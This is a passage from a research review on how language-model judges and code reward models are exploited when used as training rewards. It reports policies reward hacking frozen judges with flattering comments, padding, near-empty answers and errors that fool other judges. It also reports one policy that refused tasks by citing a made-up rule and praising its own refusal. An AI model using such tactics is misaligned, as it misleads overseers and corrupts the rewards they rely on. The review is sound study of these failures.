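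When a wrong program had the "correct code" or expert comment, the judge reasoned soundly and then gave a verdict that didn't follow, but when it had random names, the reasoning itself was wrong. A developer who reads the judge's explanations could catch the first kind of error fairly easily, but would have to work through the program to catch the second.

### Longer names and more unused code

Moon and colleagues then varied the size of two edits, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Python programs. Random one-letter names made the judge stricter, but longer ones made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length up to 48 letters, the longest tested. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Random names may also remove clues that help the judge find errors, but this can't fully explain the effect of length, because a random two-letter name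 has no more meaning than a 48-letter one.

More unused functions also made the judge more lenient. With eight of them, it accepted 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and its false positives rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. The added functions lengthened the average wrong program from 365 characters to 1,975. Zhu and colleagues found a link between length and error that harder problems may explain. Here the problem and the working code stay the same, so the added text must be the cause. It is less clear which property of the text matters, since Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate length from apparent complexity. The added functions were also competent code from correct solutions, which could itself have swayed the judge.

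### Asking the judge to write tests first

A judge that checks a program against specific inputs might be less influenced by the program's comments. Moon and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the task description, then use them to judge the program. The model predicted the program's output for each test by reading the code, without running it.

The average effect of the edits fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on wrong Python programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The judge became much less sensitive to false descriptions, but the "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before. The tests also lowered the judge's accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected more correct ones.

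### What a policy could gain from the edits

The experiment shows that these judges' verdicts depend on text that cannot affect execution, so the bias exists before any policy is trained against them. If a policy were trained on verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Java program with the "correct code" comment would receive more reward on average than the same program without it, and training would make the comment more common. The beginner comment has the opposite effect, so training could also make a policy less likely to express doubts about its code.

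This would be reward hacking, but it would not necessarily make the programs worse. With the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 79.3% of correct Java programs and 34.5% of wrong ones, up from 61.7% and 15.2% without it. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs hardly changed, so a policy that always added the comment would still earn nearly as much extra reward for writing correct code. LLaMA 3.1 70B's average accuracy on Python rose from 66% to 71% with the comment, because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs.

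Other results are more worrying. Random names and eight unused functions each reduced Gemini's average accuracy on Python from about 72% to 68%, so they weakened the link between reward and correctness as well as raising the reward. LLaMA 3.1 8B accepted wrong programs with the "correct code" comment more often than correct programs without it in all five languages. In Java, the rates were 41.0% and 19.7%. If a policy can add a comment more easily than it can fix an error, it would also gain more reward by adding the comment. Correct programs with the comment still had the highest acceptance rate, at 54.8%, unlike in the three-group example.

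Moon and colleagues chose the edits themselves and did not train a policy, so their results can't show whether a policy would discover these edits. That depends partly on how often it already writes something similar, because reinforcement learning can only reward text that the policy produces. Few models begin a program with "correct code", but many write confident comments, long names and extra helper functions. Training may also lead a policy to errors that no researcher thought to test.

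Removing comments before the judge reads the code would block four of the six edits, but comments can also help a judge assess code accurately. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested mostly newer judges on three versions of the same answers. Average accuracy was 69.3% for code without comments, 70.3% for code with comments, and 71.4% for the model's full answer, including any explanation around the code. They recommend using the full answer, which may be good advice for comparing finished programs. In training, however, the full answer gives the policy more text with which to influence the judge, and it raises accuracy by only about two points over code without comments.

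### Newer judges and trained reward models

Moon and colleagues tested models released in 2024 or early 2025, and judges have since become much more accurate on ordinary programs. Jiang and colleagues asked 26 judges to pick the correct answer from each of 5,352 pairs, which covered code generation, code repair and test writing. Strong models had written the answers, so many errors were subtle. Two of the judges Moon and colleagues had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose correctly 59% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 82%.

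More accurate judges were still somewhat sensitive to presentation. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the judge's prompt without changing the code. A distracting cue reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. The model being trained usually can't control the judge's instructions, so this result is weaker evidence of a risk in training than the same effect from a comment in the code would be.

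In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) give the best evidence that edits to the code itself now sway judges less than they once did. They trained judges to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, then tested them on lists from new problems. Drawing partly on the work of Moon and colleagues, they also edited copies of the test lists to make wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. The table shows how often judges of three sizes picked the correct program, depending on the maximum length of their reasoning in training. Guessing would score 32.1%.

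| Parameters | Reasoning limit (tokens) | Unedited | Edited | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4,096 | 42.7% | 31.2% | 11.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 16,384 | 49.6% | 41.0% | 8.6 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | 59.5% | 44.0% | 15.5 |
| 7 billion | 16,384 | 74.8% | 65.0% | 9.8 |
| 14 billion | 4,096 | 73.2% | 58.1% | 15.1 |
| 14 billion | 16,384 | 88.0% | 83.7% | 4.4 |

The largest judge with the longest reasoning lost only 4.4 points. Reasoning did not always help. A 7-billion-parameter judge that started from an ordinary chat model and gave short explanations lost 5.5 points, much less than the reasoning judge of the same size with the lower limit. The most robust judge was also the most expensive, at about $37 per training step compared with $9 for the 14-billion-parameter judge with the lower limit.

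That judge picked the correct program only 66.8% of the time from lists where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. These lists used other problems, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.0%, but it suggests that nearly correct programs, such as the middle-element median, are now a more serious problem for the best of these judges than flattering comments.

Many code reward models return only a score, without reasoning first. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. They also built a test set of about 8,900 ordinary pairs in eight languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and separately tested several models on edited pairs from *Aletheia*. Their largest model ranked 94% of the ordinary correctness pairs correctly and about 82%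 of the edited pairs. Their smallest ranked 77% and about 52% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The two sets contain different programs, so the edits may not account for the whole difference.

Comparing two models on both sets avoids that problem. The 8-billion-parameter version of Zhu and colleagues' *CodeScaler* judge and a general reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2, each got about 87% of the ordinary correctness pairs right. On the edited pairs, *CodeScaler* got about 73% right and Skywork 57%, a difference the ordinary pairs alone would not have shown.

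A judge's results can also differ from one ordinary test to another. AceCodeRM-7B, a version of the judge trained with the looser 80% cut-off, got 82% of the correctness pairs right in Paul and colleagues' test, but only 54% of the code-generation pairs in Jiang and colleagues' test. When Paul and colleagues had it rank 40 solutions to each contest problem, its ranking had almost no correlation with the true one, while *CodeScaler*'s correlation was about 0.44.

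The effect of these edits has therefore shrunk in the best trained judges, but smaller judges and general reward models still make many errors on edited programs. None of these studies tests Moon and colleagues' six edits on the leading models of 2026, so how much the edits affect those models is unknown.

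## Policies trained against a frozen language-model judge

Moon and colleagues chose their edits by hand, but a policy can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses through training alone. Most experiments showing this use mathematics or general text, not code. A school mathematics problem has one known answer, so researchers can easily measure true correctness throughout training, while no equally easy check covers everything a program does. The experiments show how policies exploit judges, but the rates may differ for code.

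### Acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat or falls

In the single-author preprint *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers. The judge was a general language model that saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. Wang prompted it to say whether the final answer was correct, and the reward rose with the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Training ran for 150 to 250 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the judge stayed frozen throughout. At intervals, Wang checked the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems against the reference answers, which played no part in the reward.

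An answer counts as accepted if its score passes a threshold that Wang fixed before training, at the level where the judge accepts 80% of correct answers. The depth of exploitation is then

(later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A depth of 0 means no change, and a depth of 1 means that the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training. Depth is an average over steps 101 to 150.

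| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
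| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

Under the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under the 7B Qwen judge, accuracy stayed flat. Across all 12 policy-judge pairings, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level, so these runs lack the early gain in true quality seen in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.

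Under the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy during training still rose from 24% to 39%, which could have looked like progress. But in training the policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities, while in the held-out test it always takes the most probable one. When Wang tested the policy both ways after 50 steps, accuracy had risen by 13 points with random draws and by 0.4 points with the most probable tokens. The policy had mostly learned to give its most probable answers more often, and had hardly learned to solve new problems.

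A control run used true correctness as the reward and kept the rest of the recipe. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe can improve that policy when the reward is right. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve under the judges may have more to do with the short training than with the judges. Its decline under the judges is harder to attribute to short training, since with the true reward it still solved 32% of the 200 problems at step 150.

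The accepted errors look like ordinary homework mistakes. In one problem, the solver has to work out how many pictures each of three children drew and add them up. The larger policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge scored this answer 0.82. Of 220 answers that the reference marked wrong but the judges accepted, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The accepted wrong answers were no longer than the rejected ones, and mostly shorter, so these policies were not exploiting a bias toward length like the one in *CodeScaler*'s judge.

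Wang lists several limits. The study covers one task, one prompt and one training recipe, with small models and only two to four runs per pairing. The judges answered in a single token without reasoning first. The program that extracted the final answers misread 5.7% of a checked sample of supposed errors. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 did the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

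### Errors that also convince other judges

A policy might learn quirks of one judge that a second judge would catch. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers to GSM8K problems. Training then raised the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

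The judge in that experiment changes along with the policy, so some of the rise could come from a more lenient judge. Zhou scored the answers again with a frozen copy of the original model, and that copy's false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%. In a control run with true correctness as the reward, the judge's verdicts were not inflated in this way, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

The errors also misled judges not used in training. The false-positive rate of a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and that of a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. When Zhou required judges from all three model families to accept an answer, the panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Wang found weaker transfer. Errors learned against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, but errors learned against the 1.5B judge hardly did. Different judges evidently miss some of the same errors,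 so a panel helps less than its size suggests.

Zhou points out that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 1 − accuracy, since a judge cannot accept more than all of the answers. When accuracy is high, the gap can therefore be small even if the judge accepts many of the wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points, but the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

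As a remedy, Zhou proposes having the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's, and accept only if the two match. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it has reached the same one itself. The false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, and it stayed at zero when Zhou used this judge as the reward in training. Simply telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped.

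This remedy is harder to apply to code, because two correct median functions may have almost no lines in common. A judge could instead first write down the output that each of several inputs should produce, but it would then have to find out what the candidate returns. If it does this by reading the code, it can be misled again, as happened when Moon and colleagues had a judge write tests first.

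Zhou's evidence for code is more limited. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for contest-style tasks and judged them itself. Before training, 30% of the programs passed the hidden tests, and the judge accepted 44.5% of those that failed. Zhou also reports that picking the best of n candidates reproduced the problem in code without any training.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

A policy can also exploit the judge much more crudely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it stopped solving the problems and wrote only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting these answers even though it was given the reference answer and only had to compare the two.

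A group-based method such as GRPO cannot correct a policy once it always gives near-empty answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts such an answer on every problem, it gets a higher average reward than honest attempts that sometimes fail, so training makes it more common. Once all eight answers in a group are near-empty and accepted, the group provides no training signal, just as when all eight fail.

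Zhao and colleagues then gave many judges ten near-empty responses, which were generic openings or just punctuation and spaces. On questions from a range of subjects, the 72B Qwen judge accepted these responses 51% of the time on average, and a 70B Llama judge accepted them 66% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. A larger judge was not safer within the Qwen family, since the 7B model accepted only 9%. Asking the judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

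To repair the weakness, the researchers took 20,000 questions from an earlier judge's training data, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and trained new judges on the combined data. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, although none had appeared in the added data. The smaller new judge agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on ordinary answers as closely as the earlier judge had.

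The repair succeeded because the bad outputs shared an obvious feature and examples of them took almost no effort to make. Cutting off the end of a solution can't produce a subtler failure, such as a fluent solution with one wrong sum. For code, *CodeScaler*'s rule of giving zero reward to any output without valid code would already block most near-empty answers. It would not block a median function whose body does nothing, since that is valid Python.

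### Patterns learned against judges that reason

Judges that reason before giving a score do better on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to training, using general chat instructions as tasks. As in the gold-model experiment, the study treated a stronger model's scores as correct. That model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while the others also learned from the stronger model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

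Policies trained against the judges without reasoning ended up severely reward hacking at every judge size up to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. The gold score of policies trained against the reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one policy, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, cited a made-up rule against such essays, and added a favourable assessment of its refusal, formatted as if it were not part of the answer. All 100 outputs followed this pattern. The gold judge still failed to detect it after Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. On a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same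 policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons.

The gold score was therefore wrong, as a synthetic gold standard can be. This may have happened because the small judges learned the gold judge's blind spot along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only the judge they trained against. The result is also evidence against choosing a judge by its agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set. A 14B judge without reasoning, given a list of criteria for each task, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, and an 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3. The gold score fell during training against the first judge and rose during training against the second, and neither judge guaranteed better answers.

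A policy that writes code could attempt something similar in a comment or in the text around the program. Running the program would immediately expose a refusal, but a judge that only reads the response doesn't have that check.

### Checking each new credit with a stronger panel

The experiments so far compare average acceptance with average accuracy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the policy gains from one stage of training to the next. They used medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

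Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged these criteria again. A new credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it, so the figures are conservative. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

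The policy trained against the weaker judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the answers never made, or accepted content that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. A judge of code might make the first mistake if a criterion requires a median function to handle lists of odd and even length, and it credits a function that just returns the middle element because that works for odd lengths.

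A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After training with the stronger judge on the medical questions, the models on the panel preferred the trained policy's answers for 86% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers for 78% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, which a policy can easily do by adding text.

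Calling three leading models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal inside the policy. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Moya and colleagues had proved that the problem cannot be detected from verdicts alone, but the rubric's text contains information that the verdicts lack. The panel also consists of language models, which may share errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

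### An exact checker for every answer

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removed that doubt by using a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Only 124,416 combinations of features exist, so a program can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that is enough to fix the decision but would not be if any feature were removed. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to such a reason, with recall, the share of a reason that the explanation cites.

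The policy was then trained on faulty checkers while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. One faulty checker rewarded any set of features that was enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason and the policy cites eight, including those three. The faulty checker gives full marks because the eight features are sufficient. The true score before penalties is the harmonic mean of precision (3/8) and recall (1), which is about 0.55.

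The policy learned to pad its explanations in this way. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the faulty checker's score ended at 0.94 on held-out cases, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.87 on average.

A checker that tested only whether the explanation named the right decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update. Random errors in reading the cited features, at rates of 5%, 15% and 30%, lowered the final true score to 0.82, 0.68 and 0.64 respectively. A checker that lacked one of the access rules did no measurable harm. Its scores were often wrong, but they mostly ranked the answers correctly, and ranking matters more than the exact scores in a group-based update.

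This suggests testing the checker before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues built pairs of explanations with known true scores and measured how often each checker preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The rate was 21% for the padding-prone checker and 50% for the one that used only the decision. They also recorded whether each checker scored explanations too high or too low on average. At the same rate of misordering, checkers that scored too high did more damage because they tended to reward a bad habit that the policy could easily adopt.

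One of the checkers used a language model, Claude Haiku, and did no measurable harm, with a final true score of 0.865. The model only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program decided whether they were the right ones. This success is narrow because most code judges have to decide correctness themselves.

The effects were also smaller in ten repeat runs with other software, models and settings. Training on the padding-prone checker always ended with a lower true score than training on the exact one, but the difference was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. In three of the ten runs, it was within two standard errors. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

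### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Developers tend to replace policies often, so they need to know whether a judge that works for one policy will work for a stronger one. If the speed and extent of exploitation depend on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, each stronger policy needs a stronger judge. If they depend mainly on the judge's own quality, a good judge might work for several generations of policies.

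*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) supports the gap account. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The policy exploited an even weaker judge faster. But weakening the judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap, so this comparison does not show which of the two accounts is correct.

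Wang pairs different policies with different judges, which allows at least a partial test of the gap account. The 3B Qwen judge is further ahead of the 0.5B policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7B judge is of the 1.5B policy. If the gap account is right, the first pairing should hold out at least as long as the second. Instead, exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pairing and 90 in the second, and a depth of 0.3 after 17 and 45 steps. A second comparison of two pairings showed a difference in the same direction.

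Better judges also tended to be exploited less deeply. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the depth of exploitation and the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to show that the first correlation is stronger than the second, particularly since the measure of the gap is calculated from the AUC.

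Holding the judge fixed makes it simpler to compare policies of different sizes. With the 3B Qwen judge, depth was 0.82 for the smaller policy and 0.65 for the larger one, the reverse of what we would expect from the gap account. With the 7B judge, depth was the same for both policies once Wang had corrected the misread answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar results over a wider range of policy sizes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Policies of two sizes also peaked at almost the same KL divergence in the gold-model experiment.

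The evidence therefore favours the judge's own quality, but AUC on ordinary answers does not fully measure that quality. In Wang's table, the 3B Llama judge has a much lower AUC than the 3B Qwen judge but almost the same depth. Of the three judge sizes Zhou compared, the one with the lowest false-positive rate at the start of training had the highest at the end. The 72B judge that accepted near-empty answers was a capable model by most other measures. Held-out tests can miss such weaknesses, as the median example showed.

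Kenton and colleagues also trained their policy to criticise its own solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The same frozen judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy rose by 2 points, nearly half of the distance to a policy trained on true correctness. Slower training may partly explain why the verdicts stayed accurate for longer, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent half of each batch on the critic. They also had to limit the length of the criticism, because in early trials without a limit the critic convinced the judge in almost every case by writing at length, whether it was right or wrong.

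These results don't rule out a sharp change once a policy is far more capable than its judge. In nearly all of Wang's pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The one smaller judge solved problems about as well as the policy did, and its depth of 0.98 was hardly different from the 0.97 of the weakest larger judge, so the comparison could not show an effect. A clean test would train a series of policies against one judge, with abilities ranging from well below the judge's to well above it.

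## Code reward models used in real training runs

Developers of large coding models have mostly used test results to reward the model, rather than a learned judge. Shum and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as recent examples. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also learned from rewards that a program could check. A few research groups have trained code generators on a judge's score. Their runs give more direct evidence about code than the experiments with school mathematics, but the groups don't always record enough to show why a run failed.

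### Four rewards on the same problems

Zhu and colleagues trained the same policy four times on 24,000 contest problems, with a different reward each time. One run gave a program 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The other three used frozen judges: the general reward model Skywork, the code judge AceCodeRM, and their own CodeScaler. They repeated the comparison with a larger policy. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests, averaged over four benchmarks.

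| Reward | Policy with 8 billion parameters | Policy with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.3 |

Training with each of the three judges improved the policy, unlike training with the judges in Wang's mathematics runs. This may be partly because these policies were base models, which had not yet learned to answer in the required format. In the CodeScaler runs, the share of outputs without valid code rose at first, then fell from 30–37% to about 7% for the smaller policy and 1.3% for the larger one. A reward that discourages invalid output can produce that part of the gain even if it is poor at telling correct programs from wrong ones. The differences between rewards were larger on Codeforces, a set of harder contest problems, where the smaller policy rose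 from 5.4% to 16.4% with tests and 19.6% with CodeScaler, but only to 8.0% with Skywork and 9.7% with AceCodeRM.

CodeScaler's lead over the tests is less surprising given its training data. Zhu and colleagues had trained it on test verdicts for the same 24,000 problems, and on programs by the same 8-billion-parameter model, so it already held much of the tests' information. Results on other problems are a better guide to how it compares with tests. On two synthetic collections, KodCode and rStarCoder, CodeScaler beat the collections' own tests by 1.7 and 0.6 points with the smaller policy, and by 1.7 and 2.2 points with the larger one.

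Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead to graded scores, which give the policy more to learn from than pass or fail. Gaps in the two synthetic collections' tests might also explain it, but the lead should then have been larger on those collections than on the original problems, which have better tests. It wasn't, although the judge's familiarity with the original problems could have hidden the difference.

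### How AceCodeRM got its labels

The way Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built AceCodeRM's training set in *ACECODER* helps explain the model's weaker results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 124,000 programming questions and make up about 20 tests for each. Many of these tests were wrong, so they had a stronger coding model write one program per question and deleted every test that the program failed. They kept 87,000 questions, with about 16 tests each.

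The filter removes bad tests only if the stronger model's program is right. If that program had computed the median by always returning one middle element of the sorted list, the filter would have deleted the correct test for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and kept every correct test with a list of odd length.

Zeng and colleagues then sampled 16 programs per question and formed about 300,000 pairs. The winner had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and the loser had to pass at least one test but trail the winner by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that failed every test because many of them failed over small syntax errors or missing packages. As a result, AceCodeRM had no examples of this kind of broken code, which a policy in training often writes. The pairs also never showed a near miss losing to a correct program, since a median function that passes 90% of its tests trails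 a correct one by only 10 points.

A judge trained this way can still be useful for choosing among finished programs. When AceCodeRM picked the best of 64 programs by Llama 3.1 8B, the average benchmark score was 49.3%, compared with 40.9% for the model's single most likely answer. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, however, the score fell from 76.5% with 16 candidates to 74.6% with 64. Over-optimisation could explain this, but so could chance, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 49.3% with the same increase in candidates.

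### What CodeScaler's safeguards contribute

Zhu and colleagues trained their judge on a policy's own programs and on solutions to other problems. They also gave an output zero unless it contained a single block of syntactically valid Python. Without this check, a judge that only reads the code might give a high score to a plausible program with a missing bracket. Rewards based on running tests don't need the check, because such a program fails the tests.

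Adding the reward-side safeguards, a syntax check and a zero floor, to Skywork raised the smaller policy's average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler under the same safeguards raised it to 38.6%. CodeScaler is Skywork with further training on code pairs, so this second comparison isolates the effect of that training. The training therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the total improvement over plain Skywork, and the safeguards account for the rest.

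The quality of the labels behind those pairs also mattered, and a judge trained on weaker labels can be a worse reward than the imperfect tests it replaces. Zhu and colleagues trained a second judge on programs labelled by KodCode's machine-made tests, then used each judge to train a policy on rStarCoder's problems. On Codeforces, the policy reached 16.0% with the original judge and 11.6% with the KodCode judge, compared with 13.2% when rStarCoder's own tests were the reward.

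The case for requiring a winner to pass every test is less clear. Relaxing the requirement to 70% of tests lowered the policy's average score by 0.6 points, but nearly all of the loss was on MBPP, where the score fell from 75.9% to 71.1%. On the two contest benchmarks, the policy trained with the looser judge scored higher, by 1.1 points on CodeContests and 1.8 points on Codeforces.

CodeScaler also has a bias against short programs. Zhu and colleagues examined 166 groups in which the lowest-scoring program was correct. These programs were about half as long as incorrect programs that scored lowest in their groups, and they used recursion and several small functions more often. Training a policy on such scores can discourage concise solutions, even when they work.

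### Equal at choosing, unequal in training

Developers often compare judges by best-of-n because it needs no training run, but the results can be misleading about which judge works better as a reward. The smallest CodeScaler judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, was worse than Skywork at picking the best of eight programs, averaging 38.2% compared with 41.2%. But the policy trained with the CodeScaler judge reached 35.4%, while the one trained with Skywork reached 32.0%, even with the safeguards.

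Shum and colleagues found a clearer example with agents that fix bugs in real software. They tested these agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports with tests for each fix. Two early versions of their judge, A and B, raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when used to choose among finished attempts. Training with judge A went smoothly, but training with judge B became unstable and collapsed.

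The two judges differed in ways that best-of-n did not reveal. Judge A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of judge B's. Judge B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. Best-of-n uses only the attempt with the highest score, so errors lower in the ranking have no effect there, but they do affect training, where every attempt in the group contributes to the update.

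Later experiments that varied the mix of training labels showed the same thing on a larger scale. One judge learned from two successful attempts for every failed one, and another from one successful attempt for every eight failures. On attempts by the strongest agent, the calibration error was 0.121 for the first judge and 0.541 for the second. The success rate when each judge picked the best of 32 attempts was nearly the same, at 71.0% and 70.6%.

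It is harder to say which difference made judge B fail, because the two judges differed in AUC, calibration and training data all at once. Both had 20,000 training examples, but judge A's came from several policies and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. Judge B's came from one outside model's attempts at one collection, with one success for every four failures.

Calibration alone is a doubtful explanation. If a judge halves every score, its calibration becomes much worse but its AUC stays the same. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the halving, so the policy gets exactly the same update. Shum and colleagues derive their argument for calibration from a simpler method without this normalisation. In the group-based runs they report, errors that reorder the attempts are a more likely cause of trouble than scores that are uniformly too high or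 too low.

### Reward hacking or a bad signal

A policy can get worse under a judge without hacking it. If the judge's scores are mostly noise, the policy can drift into worse behaviour without gaining any reward. A developer needs to see the curves for both the judge's score and correctness to distinguish this drift from hacking.

Zhu and colleagues observed two different failures when they added 20,000 synthetic problems without tests to the original 24,000. With Skywork as the judge, training collapsed. The policy's responses became extremely long, and their scores dropped rapidly. Since the policy was losing reward, the collapse itself was not reward hacking, whatever had started it.

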